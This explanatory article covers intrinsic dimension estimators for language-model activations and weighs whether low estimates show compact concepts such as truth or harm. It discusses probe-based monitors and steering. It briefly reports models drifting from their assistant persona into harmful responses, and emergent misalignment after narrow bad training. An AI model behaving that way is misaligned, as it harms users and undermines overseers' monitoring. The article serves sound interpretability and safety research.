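# What intrinsic dimension estimates of activations can and cannot show about concept representations

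## What intrinsic dimension is and how it is estimated from activations

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies locally. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2 whether it is flat or rolled into a tube, because from any point you can move along the paper in only two independent directions. Statisticians have worked on estimating this number from samples of points since the 1970s, and researchers have recently applied their methods to neural network activations. The estimates are usually far below the number of coordinates in each activation vector. Some researchers interpret a low estimate as a sign that the network holds one compact concept, such as truth or harm. How well the estimate supports that interpretation depends on what it measures and how researchers compute it.

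### Activations as a cloud of points

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each token position. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that vector. The residual stream has the same number of entries at every layer. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) note in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* that this makes layers easier to compare than in image networks, where the number of entries changes between layers.

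An activation with D coordinates is a point in D-dimensional space. Estimators work on the cloud of points formed by activations from many texts. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023) describe a typical procedure in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*. They split texts that exceed the model's input window, run each piece through the model, and keep only the last token's activation at every layer, because only the last position has access to all the other tokens. This gives one table per layer, with a row for each piece of text and a column for each coordinate. An estimator then computes a single number from each table. Their datasets had at least 10,000 texts each. For OPT-6.7b, an open model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, the estimates were on the order of 10.

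Joshi and colleagues also use the last token, but their texts are multiple-choice questions, and in each layer they record both the feed-forward block's output before it joins the residual stream and the residual stream afterwards. So "the intrinsic dimension of layer 20" is ambiguous without the place in the layer, the token position and the set of texts.

Researchers can also label the points in the same cloud and train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, to read a property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. If true statements fall towards one end of some direction in activation space and false ones towards the other, that direction is a truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examines how universal such directions are. Unlike a probe, which needs labels, the standard intrinsic dimension estimators use only the distances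 between points, so mislabelling the data would not change their estimates.

### Lines, circles and rolled-up sheets

"Dimension" can mean three different numbers, even for a simple shape. The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates, which depends only on the model's design and is 4,096 for OPT-6.7b. The embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the points. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to move while staying on the shape.

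| Shape in a space of 4,096 coordinates | Ambient | Embedding | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4,096 | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 4,096 | 2 | 1 |
| Flat sheet | 4,096 | 2 | 2 |
| Rolled-up sheet | 4,096 | 3 | 2 |

A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because one angle specifies any point on it. Its embedding dimension is 2 because it fits in a plane but not on a straight line. The gap between the two can be larger. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, describe recordings from mouse brain cells that track head direction. The cells' joint activity lay on a ring, and position along the ring matched the direction the animal was facing, so the intrinsic dimension was 1. But the ring was so twisted that its embedding dimension was much larger. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A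 Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, construct a "deformed sphere" of any intrinsic dimension d that needs a flat subspace of at least 2d dimensions to contain it.

Mathematicians call such shapes manifolds: however much they bend overall, a small enough patch is nearly flat and d coordinates describe it. There is also a definition that does without patches and starts from probability, and Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, treat it as the target of the common estimators. Let P(x, r) be the probability that a randomly drawn point falls within distance r of the point x. On a line, doubling r roughly doubles this probability. On a sheet it quadruples, and in ten dimensions it goes up by a factor of 1,024. The dimension is the power of r at which the probability grows:

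$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log P(x, r)}{\log r}$$

The definition applies at a single point x, so the dimension may differ across a cloud. An estimate for one point from its neighbours is called a local intrinsic dimension. The definition also takes r to zero, which no finite sample allows, so in practice an estimator works at whatever distance the neighbours lie.

### Counting linear components

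Many studies report a linear measure instead, which they compute from the covariance matrix of the activations. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_D$ are the variances of the cloud along a set of perpendicular directions, the principal components. The effective rank at a share τ is the smallest number m of components for which

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_m}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_D} \ge \tau$$

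The choice of τ is a convention. Jazayeri and Ostojic mention 80% as a common one, and they use this count as their working measure of embedding dimension in noisy data, where a strict count would include every direction that has any noise in it. The participation ratio has no threshold:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly m. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count: one more tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by 1 but barely changes the participation ratio. The participation ratio never exceeds the rank. Suppose a cloud has variances 6, 2, 1 and 1 along four directions and none along the others. Its rank is 4, and its participation ratio is 100/42, or about 2.4. Its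 effective rank is 2 with a threshold of 80% of the variance, 3 with 90% and 4 with 95%. All of these values are correct for the same cloud, so readers can't interpret a reported "rank of 3" without knowing the threshold.

The estimate also depends on whether one subtracts the average activation first. Without that step, the eigenvalues measure total squared size instead of variance, and a large offset shared by all the activations can take up a component by itself.

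For points spread evenly round a circle, the two nonzero eigenvalues are equal and the participation ratio is 2. The circle's intrinsic dimension is 1, but no linear count that includes the whole circle gives that value. Linear counts can also be lower than the intrinsic dimension. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports class-by-class measurements of photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The participation ratio was about 10, and a nearest-neighbour estimate on the same images was about 20. The participation ratio weights each direction by its variance, so a direction with little variance adds little to it. Such a direction can still account for much of the distance between close neighbours, because those distances are all short.

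### Dimensions that need labels or interventions

Neither kind of number describes a particular concept. To get one that does, researchers have to specify the concept, and *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does so in two ways. It studies whether a model's activations separate correct from incorrect answers, and it distinguishes three quantities.

They estimate the intrinsic dimension by pooling the activations for correct and incorrect answers and running a nearest-neighbour estimator on them without labels. For what they call the discriminative dimension, they use partial least squares, which finds the directions along which activations vary most closely with the labels. They train a probe on one such direction, then on two, and so on. The discriminative dimension is the number of directions at which the probe does best.

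The causal dimension is the number of directions that must be swapped between examples to change the model's behaviour as the concept predicts. Cho and colleagues measure it by intervening on activations with distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activation space and then swaps k of the rotated coordinates between a correct and an incorrect example. If those k coordinates carry the distinction, the model's prediction should flip.

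These quantities can differ at the same layer of the same model. For example, take a model's activations on 10,000 statements of varied topics and styles, half of them true. The activations might have an intrinsic dimension of 15 and an effective rank of 200, while exchanging one direction might be enough to flip the model's classification of a statement as true or false. The three figures would be consistent because they measure different things.

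### TwoNN

TwoNN, the most widely used estimator, is also one of the simplest. It uses two distances per point, those to the point's two nearest neighbours. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method.

Pick a point in the cloud. Let $r_1$ be the distance to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ the distance to its second nearest. Assume that around this point, at least out to $r_2$, the cloud is flat, has d dimensions and has constant density. Now consider the ball of radius $r_2$. Apart from the centre, exactly one data point lies inside it, namely the nearest neighbour, and under constant density that neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. A smaller ball of radius $r_2/m$ takes up a share $m^{-d}$ of the larger one, because volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of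 the radius. So the nearest neighbour lies within $r_2/m$ with probability $m^{-d}$. But the nearest neighbour lies within $r_2/m$ precisely when the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ is greater than m. Writing F(μ) for the probability that the ratio is at most μ, this gives

$$1 - F(\mu) = \mu^{-d}$$

Facco and colleagues derive the same law from volumes. The ball out to the first neighbour has volume $v_1 = \omega r_1^d$, where ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1, and the shell between the first and second neighbours has volume $v_2 = \omega (r_2^d - r_1^d)$. If the points lie at random with density ρ, these two volumes are independent draws from an exponential distribution with rate ρ, like the waiting times between random arrivals. Their ratio, $R = v_2/v_1 = \mu^d - 1$, has probability density $1/(1+R)^2$, which does not depend on ρ. Activations are denser in some places than in others, but the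 density does not have to be estimated as long as it is roughly constant out to each point's second neighbour.

TwoNN's other requirement is flatness over that same short range. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux place TwoNN in a large family of "flatness-based" estimators, which treat a small neighbourhood as if it had no curvature. They observe that TwoNN takes this to the extreme by using the smallest neighbourhood available.

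To get from the law to an estimate, take logarithms of both sides:

$$-\ln\left(1 - F(\mu)\right) = d \ln \mu$$

This is a straight line through the origin with slope d. Facco and colleagues compute the ratio for every point, sort the ratios, give the i-th smallest of N the value F = i/N, and fit the line. They leave out the largest tenth of the ratios because a few points with a very distant second neighbour can lower the slope. In one of their tests, 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed cloud of dimension 20, the slope was 6.05 with all the points and 22.16 without the top tenth. Trimming made little difference for better-behaved shapes. The estimate for a rolled-up sheet was 2.01 either way, and the estimate for a uniformly filled cube of dimension 14 went from 14.09 to 13.91.

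The slope is one way to read off d. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, give another. If μ follows the law above, then ln μ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, and the value of d that makes n observed ratios most probable is n divided by the sum of their logarithms. That figure is a little too high on average. Replacing n by n − 1 corrects it:

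$$\hat d = \frac{n-1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \mu_i}$$

### An example with five ratios

Suppose a sample has only five points, with these ratios of second to first neighbour distance:

| Ratio μ | ln μ | 1 / ln μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.049 | 20.5 |
| 1.10 | 0.095 | 10.5 |
| 1.20 | 0.182 | 5.5 |
| 1.35 | 0.300 | 3.3 |
| 1.60 | 0.470 | 2.1 |

The logarithms add up to about 1.10. Dividing 5 by that sum gives an estimate of about 4.6. The small-sample correction divides 4 by the sum instead, which gives about 3.6. The line fit gives about 5.3 without the largest ratio, for which F = 1 and the logarithm is infinite. Denti and colleagues' formula for a 95% confidence interval gives about 1.5 to 9.3.

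Five points can illustrate the arithmetic but are too few for a useful estimate. With 10,000 points, the correction changes the estimate by a hundredth of a percent, and the random error is about 1% of d. That 1% includes only sampling variation when the assumptions hold, not the estimator's bias, which depends on d and on the number of points because neighbours move closer together as a sample grows. *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates* (2026) works out this relation.

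The average of ln μ is 1/d, so it is very small when the dimension is high. At the median, the second neighbour is 41% farther away than the first in 2 dimensions, 7% farther in 10 dimensions, and 0.7% farther in 100. To tell a dimension of 100 from one of 110, an estimator has to distinguish a median ratio of 1.0070 from one of 1.0063. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) state in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* that the distribution of ratios collapses onto the value 1 as d grows without bound. Estimates therefore depend on much smaller differences in distance at high dimensions than at low ones, and small departures from the assumptions can affect them as much as the dimension itself does.

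### More neighbours: the MLE and Gride

Thirteen years before TwoNN, Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, had started from the same assumptions and used more neighbours. They count the data points within distance t of a point x as t increases. With constant density in d dimensions, new points turn up at a rate proportional to $t^{d-1}$, the growth of the surface of a d-dimensional ball. The d that makes the observed distances most probable is the maximum-likelihood estimate, or MLE:

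$$\hat d_k(x) = \left( \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln \frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)} \right)^{-1}$$

Here $T_j(x)$ is the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, and the researcher chooses k. Levina and Bickel note that dividing by k − 2 instead of k − 1 removes the bias when the sample is large.

This is a rough estimate of the local intrinsic dimension at one point. By Levina and Bickel's approximation, its variance is $d^2/(k-3)$, so with 20 neighbours the typical error is about a quarter of d. With k = 2, the sum has one term and the formula becomes 1/ln μ, which is the last column of the table. Schulte and Rügamer therefore describe TwoNN as the special case of the MLE with k = 2.

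What remains is how to turn thousands of local estimates into one. Levina and Bickel simply average them over all the points, and then over a range of k from 10 to 20. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani suggested in 2005 that one should average the inverses instead and invert the result:

$$\hat d = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat d_k(x_i)} \right)^{-1}$$

Their suggestion to average the inverses follows from maximum likelihood. If all the points share one dimension d, the estimate should maximise the joint probability of all the distances, and in that calculation the logarithms from different points add up. For the five ratios, the plain average of the last column is 8.4, while averaging the inverses and inverting the result gives 4.6, the same as the uncorrected TwoNN estimate. The plain average is higher because a point whose two neighbours lie at almost equal distances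 contributes an enormous local estimate. The gap is largest with two neighbours and shrinks as k grows. At k = 20, the plain average should be only about 6% too high.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) describes both versions of the MLE. In work on language models, Joshi and colleagues list the two averages as alternatives, while Cho and colleagues average the local estimates over samples and over k from 5 to 20. Two papers that report "the MLE" may therefore have computed slightly different quantities.

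The third estimator, Gride, keeps TwoNN's single ratio per point but lets the researcher choose which neighbours go into it. Denti and colleagues take the ratio of the distance to neighbour number $n_2$ over the distance to a closer neighbour, number $n_1$. Under the same assumptions as before, this ratio μ has the probability density

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d}{B(n_1,\, n_2 - n_1)}\; \mu^{-n_1 d - 1} \left(1 - \mu^{-d}\right)^{n_2 - n_1 - 1}, \qquad \mu > 1$$

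where B is the beta function, a standard normalising factor. Setting $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 2$ gives back TwoNN's law. For most other choices there is no neat formula for the best d, and a computer searches for it numerically.

Gride lets one choose the scale at which dimension is estimated. The ratio of the distances to the 64th and 32nd neighbours describes a much wider ball than the ratio for the second and first, and a cloud can have different dimensions at different scales. Levina and Bickel give the example of a noisy line, which can reasonably be called one-dimensional or two-dimensional. Facco and colleagues had already proposed increasing the scale by discarding part of the data, so that the remaining neighbours lie farther apart. Gride keeps all the data, so its estimates fluctuate less, but the density has to stay roughly constant over the whole of the wider ball.

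Schulte and Rügamer applied it to three language models with 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia text. They used six scales, starting with the first and second neighbours and doubling both numbers each time up to the 32nd and 64th, and also averaged the six results. A plot across scales is more informative than any single figure because it shows whether the estimate holds steady as the neighbourhood grows.

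### From a number to a claim about a concept

None of these formulas contains a concept. A good deal of research nevertheless concerns compact representations of concepts in language models. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), for example, starts from evidence that models often encode a linear subspace of low rank that separates true from false statements across many domains, and investigates how such a "truth subspace" arises. That evidence comes from labelled statements. Someone who begins with a low intrinsic dimension, say an estimate of 12 in a space of 4,096 coordinates, and wants to conclude that the model has one shared concept of truth has to take four steps:

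1. **The estimate is near the true dimension of the activations.** Around a typical point, the activations really do vary in about 12 independent directions.
2. **That dimension belongs to the concept.** The 12 directions are ways in which the model represents truth, and do not come from whatever else varies among the texts in the sample.
3. **A low-dimensional representation is a single one.** The activations form one representation of truth, and not several compact ones that lie in different parts of the space.
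4. **The model uses it across domains.** The same representation affects what the model does with a claim about geography, a sum and a medical question.

Each step needs different evidence. Researchers can test an estimator on point clouds of known dimension. To find out whether a dimension belongs to a concept, they can change the texts and hold the concept fixed, or the reverse. Determining whether there is one representation or several requires comparing directions from different domains. Determining whether the model uses a representation requires intervening on the activations and observing the output.

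## The case that a low dimension shows one compact concept

Researchers rarely write out the whole inference from a low dimension to a single concept, but a reasonable argument supports it. An activation in a medium-sized language model has around 4,000 coordinates, and the transformer's design allows activations to vary along all of them. If they vary in only ten or twenty directions, a simple explanation is that the model computes a few internal variables and reuses them whatever the text is about.

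### The argument from compactness

A model that can recognise 55 kinds of harmful request, from employment scams to weapons, might have learned 55 unrelated detectors or one variable for harm that it uses for all of them. These possibilities can be distinguished by counting the linear components needed to reach 95% of the total squared size of the detectors' directions. Fifty-five random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so they need about 52 components, while 55 copies of one direction need only one. A count close to 1 would therefore be very surprising if the detectors were unrelated, but expected if they shared one variable.

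There is also a reason to expect training to favour reuse of circuitry. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) suggest in *Where is the Mind?* that a language model with fixed capacity can represent more if the characters it adopts, or personas, share most of their circuitry and differ along only a few directions.

*Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) offers evidence that the low dimension of activations is not forced by the architecture. In every model it covers, the sequences of activations during reasoning collapsed onto low-dimensional manifolds. The same models' embeddings, vectors that represent pieces of text, had an intrinsic dimension close to the number of coordinates, so there was room for far more variation. Joshi and colleagues mostly found estimates between 5 and 38 in models whose activations have 768 to 4,096 coordinates, regardless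 of model size and number of layers. They conclude that all these networks learn to compress language information into a space of similar dimension.

The argument is weaker for estimates like these than for the 55 detectors. A nearest-neighbour estimate covers everything that varies in the activations, and a concept with only two values might add nothing to it. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, each point's nearest neighbours lie in its own cluster, so the width of the gap between the clusters doesn't affect the estimate. An estimate of 12 is therefore compatible with zero, one or several truth variables.

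### Why safety researchers would like it to be true

Monitoring a single direction takes very little compute compared with running the model. To find how far an activation lies along the direction, researchers multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. They can also add a multiple of the direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour, which is called steering.

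Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give a possible example of one compact concept in *The Assistant Axis*. They prompted three open models to play 275 roles, averaged the activations over the responses in each role, and looked for the main directions of variation. The first direction had roles such as "evaluator" and "consultant" at one end and "bard" and "ghost" at the other. They then defined an axis from the average role to the model's default assistant character. In conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, the activations drifted away from the assistant end, and the models sometimes then behaved harmfully. Keeping the activations within a normal range along this axis made harmful or bizarre responses less common without degrading the models' capabilities.

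If a model instead represented each kind of harm separately, a monitor would need a direction for every kind and would miss any that nobody had thought to include. A shared direction should also work on new kinds of harm. These benefits are a good reason to want the claim to be true, but they also make it more harmful to accept the claim wrongly, because a monitor for one direction would give no warning in a domain where the model used another.

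### Local intrinsic dimension and truthful answers

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) made an early attempt to connect truthfulness with intrinsic dimension in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*. They hypothesised that truthful answers have a lower local intrinsic dimension than untruthful ones. They supposed that truthful text is closer to natural language and so more structured, whereas a made-up answer joins a human-written question to a continuation from the model's own distribution, and mixing the two distributions should raise the dimension. This reasoning has little to do with a compact concept of truth.

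Yin and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. The questions in TriviaQA and HotpotQA come without any supporting text, while those in CoQA and TydiQA-GP are about a passage. An answer counted as truthful if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. They took the activation at the last token of each answer and applied the MLE with 500 neighbours, which gives one estimate per answer. They also used GeoMLE, a corrected version that computes the estimate for a range of neighbourhood sizes, fits a curve to how the estimate changes with distance, and extrapolates the curve to a distance of zero.

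The table gives each method's AUC for the smaller model with no example questions in the prompt. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random truthful answer above a random untruthful one, and 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. The trained classifier used 3,000 labelled examples per dataset.

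| Dataset | Local dimension (MLE) | Local dimension (GeoMLE) | Semantic entropy | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.690 | 0.666 |
| TydiQA-GP | 0.735 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.628 |
| TriviaQA | 0.754 | 0.771 | 0.718 | 0.624 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.536 |
| Average | 0.737 | 0.746 | 0.694 | 0.614 |

A truthful answer had a lower estimate than an untruthful one about three times in four, which is better than the alternatives here but far from reliable. The lead nearly disappeared when the prompt included five example questions with answers. With five examples, semantic entropy did slightly better on HotpotQA with the larger model, at 0.781 against 0.769. On TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, later researchers found that local intrinsic dimension scored close to chance.

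The difference in dimension was modest. The MLE gave 9.4 for truthful answers and 12.4 for untruthful ones on TriviaQA, and 14.5 and 16.6 on CoQA. Truthful answers on CoQA had a higher estimate than untruthful answers on TriviaQA, so no single threshold separates truthful from untruthful answers across both datasets. Yin and colleagues accept that their estimates may be biased, but argue that only the comparisons matter for detection.

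The estimates may also not be very local. With 2,000 answers, 500 neighbours are a quarter of the dataset, and detection kept improving as the number of neighbours rose, until they were nearly the whole dataset. At that size, the estimate for an answer depends on how its distances to all the other answers are spread out, which may help to spot errors without measuring the dimension around that point. Detection was also little worse when the neighbours came from a different dataset, with AUCs between 0.724 and 0.765, which Yin and colleagues take as a sign that the method generalises.

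The estimates rose from the early layers to the middle ones and then fell towards the end, a shape that Yin and colleagues call a "hunchback". They suggest that the model gathers information from the context in the first few layers and condenses it in the last ones to choose the next word. The AUC followed a similar curve one or two layers later. They therefore used the layer just after the one with the highest total estimate for detection, a choice that requires no labels. Detection worked best close to the layer where the activations were least compact, which does not fit well with the argument from compactness.

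In the first of two further experiments on their explanation, they gave the model the beginning of a correct answer and let it finish. When the question was who played the title role in the Flint films, the model completed "James" as "James Garner" instead of the correct "James Coburn". The estimates at the final token were 4.8 for the correct answer, 5.1 for the model's own wrong answer and 7.0 for this mixed answer. In all five of their published examples, the mixed answer has the highest final estimate, and in four the correct answer has the lowest. Five examples aren't many, but the differences are in the direction the mixing hypothesis predicts.

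In the second experiment, Yin and colleagues trained the smaller model to follow instructions and estimated the intrinsic dimension of its activations every 300 steps. The estimates and the accuracy on TriviaQA and TydiQA-GP both tended to rise during training, so a lower dimension did not go with a more accurate model in this case. The researchers think the representations may have become richer.

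Yin and colleagues use nearest neighbours to estimate local intrinsic dimension for single answers, and conclude that it is a useful signal of correctness. They present their method as a replacement for truth directions, which they say "do not always exist" and vary with the task, the layer and the style of prompt, and they do not conclude that the model has a truth direction.

### Fifty-five probes for harm

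The 55 kinds of harmful request come from *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025), which trained a linear probe for each of these subcategories of harm on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each probe learned to tell 10 harmful prompts from 10 ordinary ones, using the activations at all their tokens. The paper mainly used the output of the attention blocks, the parts of a layer that move information between token positions, because probes did better there than on the residual stream.

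A trained probe's weight vector is the direction along which it separates harmful from ordinary text. Shah and colleagues stacked the 55 weight vectors for each layer and computed the effective rank at 95%. The rank was 1 in every layer except the second to last. If the vectors in those layers were all the same length, their typical angle from one common direction would be about 13 degrees or less. Shah and colleagues conclude that the "harmfulness subspace" is low-rank and linear.

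This result is striking, but it measures the linear dimension of a set of 55 probe directions. The model's activations on harmful prompts could have a much higher dimension. The calculation also did not subtract the average probe direction first, so anything the probes share counts in full, including whatever comes from the single set of ordinary prompts they all used for contrast.

The words that scored highest on the probes raise some doubt about what the common direction is. For a sample of the probes, Shah and colleagues listed the ten highest-scoring words from a separate collection of texts. The lists for the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 share nine words, including "the", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". This overlap is expected if the two probes point in almost the same direction, but most of the shared words have no clear connection with harm.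 When Shah and colleagues grouped the weight vectors by similarity, the groups did not match the broader categories of harm either.

They also tested directly whether a single direction represents each subcategory. For an activation x and a probe with weight vector w, they removed the part of x that lies along w:

$$x' = x - \frac{x^\top w}{w^\top w}\, w$$

Shah and colleagues then trained new probes on what was left. If harm had occupied only that one direction, the new probes should have failed. Their mean accuracy was about 0.87, compared with 0.90 before, so at least one other direction separated harmful from ordinary prompts almost as well. The new weight vectors were also nearly parallel to each other, though less so than the first set. Their effective rank was 1 in every layer only after the threshold was lowered to 84%. The original rank of 1 shows that the probes share a best direction,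 but it doesn't show how many directions carry the information. Shah and colleagues suggest that each subcategory may have a more complicated, nonlinear representation.

Some of this redundancy may have come from the small samples. Twenty prompts can differ in length, topic and phrasing as well as in harmfulness, and a probe can use any of these differences. The test set held a tenth of the data, about two prompts' worth of text per subcategory, so the test accuracy for any one subcategory is imprecise.

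The probes did considerably worse on new data. Shah and colleagues combined the 55 probes by taking the highest score that any of them gave, and tested this combined probe on 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. Mean accuracy across layers was 0.65, compared with 0.90 on test data like the training data. The combined probe detected HarmBench prompts well in the middle layers but tended to classify them as safe in the early and late ones. With a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, it missed many more of the harmful prompts overall, and the effective rank reached 1 only at lower thresholds than for Llama. A direction shared by 55 kinds of harm should also distinguish other harmful prompts from harmless ones, particularly from maths problems, so these scores count against the simplest reading of the rank.

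Steering Llama along the dominant direction made its harmful responses rarer but slightly reduced its general ability. Removing directions had much less effect on safety. The share of safe responses rose from 0.89 to 0.91 whether Shah and colleagues removed the whole subspace or only its dominant direction. They take the match as support for low rank, but two interventions with almost no effect would give similar results whatever the rank.

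Overall, they conclude that one dominant vector captures much of the structure in the probe directions. This is narrower than the claim that the model uses one concept of harm across domains. They warn that their method for finding the directions is imprecise and that the results apply only to the part of the model they probed.

### Papers that claim one shared concept

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 make a claim closer to the strong one, but they mostly support it with evidence other than intrinsic dimension estimates. Beckmann and Butlin come nearest to arguing from dimension alone. They ask whether a model's personas form a structured space, and reason that a space with as many dimensions as the residual stream would have little structure. They cite Lu and colleagues' finding that 4 components explain 70% of the variance among roles in Gemma 2 27B, and call the low dimensionality "a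 good indicator". They admit that the evidence is limited to one study of a few open models.

The figure of 4 is an effective rank with a fairly lenient threshold, and the other two models needed 8 and 19 components. Lu and colleagues also averaged the activations over many responses before counting components, which removes most of the variation within a role. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components of persona space accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance, and Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. The result supports the idea that a few directions distinguish the roles, but it doesn't show that the model's activations as a whole are low-dimensional. It also doesn't show one compact concept, because several directions for personas are not one concept.

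In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) states that "Truth is one-dimensional" in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for facts the model has learned. Vicidomini took pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracted the activations within each pair, and found the dominant direction of the differences. On 45 pairs about familiar facts, this direction had an AUC of 0.938, and adding a second direction did not help. The evidence for the claim is therefore how well directions classify labelled pairs.

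Vicidomini's other results limit the claim considerably. A probe with access to the whole activation reached 0.989 on the same pairs. On a mixture of two datasets, the single direction fell to 0.638, while the full probe reached 0.841. A direction fitted to affirmative sentences had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated sentences above true ones. Without a full stop after the answer word, the last token was the answer itself, and the average gap between the full probe and the single direction across six models shrank from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth then looked one-dimensional in all six, which Vicidomini attributes to the identity of the answer word.

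*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) argues that one shared structure underlies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Nadaf extracted a subspace distinguishing reckless from cautious personas in each of four domains and found that the four overlapped 657 times as much as random subspaces would. Nadaf chose to give each subspace four dimensions, so the low rank can't be evidence for the paper's conclusion. The high overlap isn't enough by itself either, since subspaces for writing style overlapped even more (0.801 against 0.513). An intervention provides better evidence. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout training, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, though the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour.

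*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also argues, without counting dimensions, that different types of harm share a mechanism. Disabling a small set of parameters identified from one type of harm reduced harmful responses of other types. This tests for a shared mechanism much more directly than measuring a rank does.

A low rank can also come from repeated wording in the training data rather than from a shared concept. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traces the low-dimensional structure of refusals partly to training data in which many refusals begin with the same words. The direction with the most variance also may not be the one the model uses. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the highest-variance component of the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts was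 the most closely aligned with harm, yet transferring it between prompts had almost no effect on the model's refusals or its judgements of harm.

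## The case for comparing estimates across layers and inputs

Many researchers agree with Yin and colleagues that comparing estimates can be useful even if the estimates are biased, just as a scale that always reads 10% low still ranks people correctly by weight. An estimate of 12 may be far from the true dimension of a layer's activations, but if another layer gives 20 with the same texts and estimator, the two layers' activations differ in some way.

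This argument depends on a condition, which is easier to see if we write the estimate as a function of four things:

$$\hat d = g(d, N, k, S)$$

Here d is the true dimension, N is the number of points, k is the number of neighbours, and S is everything else about the cloud, such as its density, curvature, noise and clusters. If g increases with d, and N, k and S are the same for two clouds, then the cloud with the higher estimate has the higher dimension. Researchers can fix N and k but not S, because each layer rearranges the points. Schulte and Rügamer therefore argue that comparisons are meaningful only if the bias is consistent. They also prove that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, although the estimates often do.

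A weaker claim doesn't require the estimator's bias to be consistent. If two clouds get different estimates, they differ in some way that affects the estimator, and that difference may correlate with something worth knowing about the model. Most of the evidence below supports only this weaker claim.

### The rise and fall across layers

In the best-known pattern, reported by Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, the estimate rose across the layers of trained image networks and then fell towards the output. Its value in the last hidden layer predicted accuracy on new images. Neither result appeared in untrained networks, in networks trained on random labels, or with linear measures.

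Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a similar profile in five language models, each with 32 layers. They took five sets of 10,000 passages of 20 words from each of three text collections and ran Gride on the last token's activations. In four of the models, the estimate began to rise around layer 6 or 7, and the peak was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7b, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23.

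They interpret the peak as a phase of abstraction, in which the model moves from representing the surface of the text to representing its grammar and meaning. Probes for sentence length became less accurate through the peak. Probes that detect swapped words, reversed clauses or an out-of-place word reached or approached their best accuracy there. Classifiers for sentiment and toxicity also levelled off at the peak. As with Yin and colleagues' detector, the best results came where intrinsic dimension was highest.

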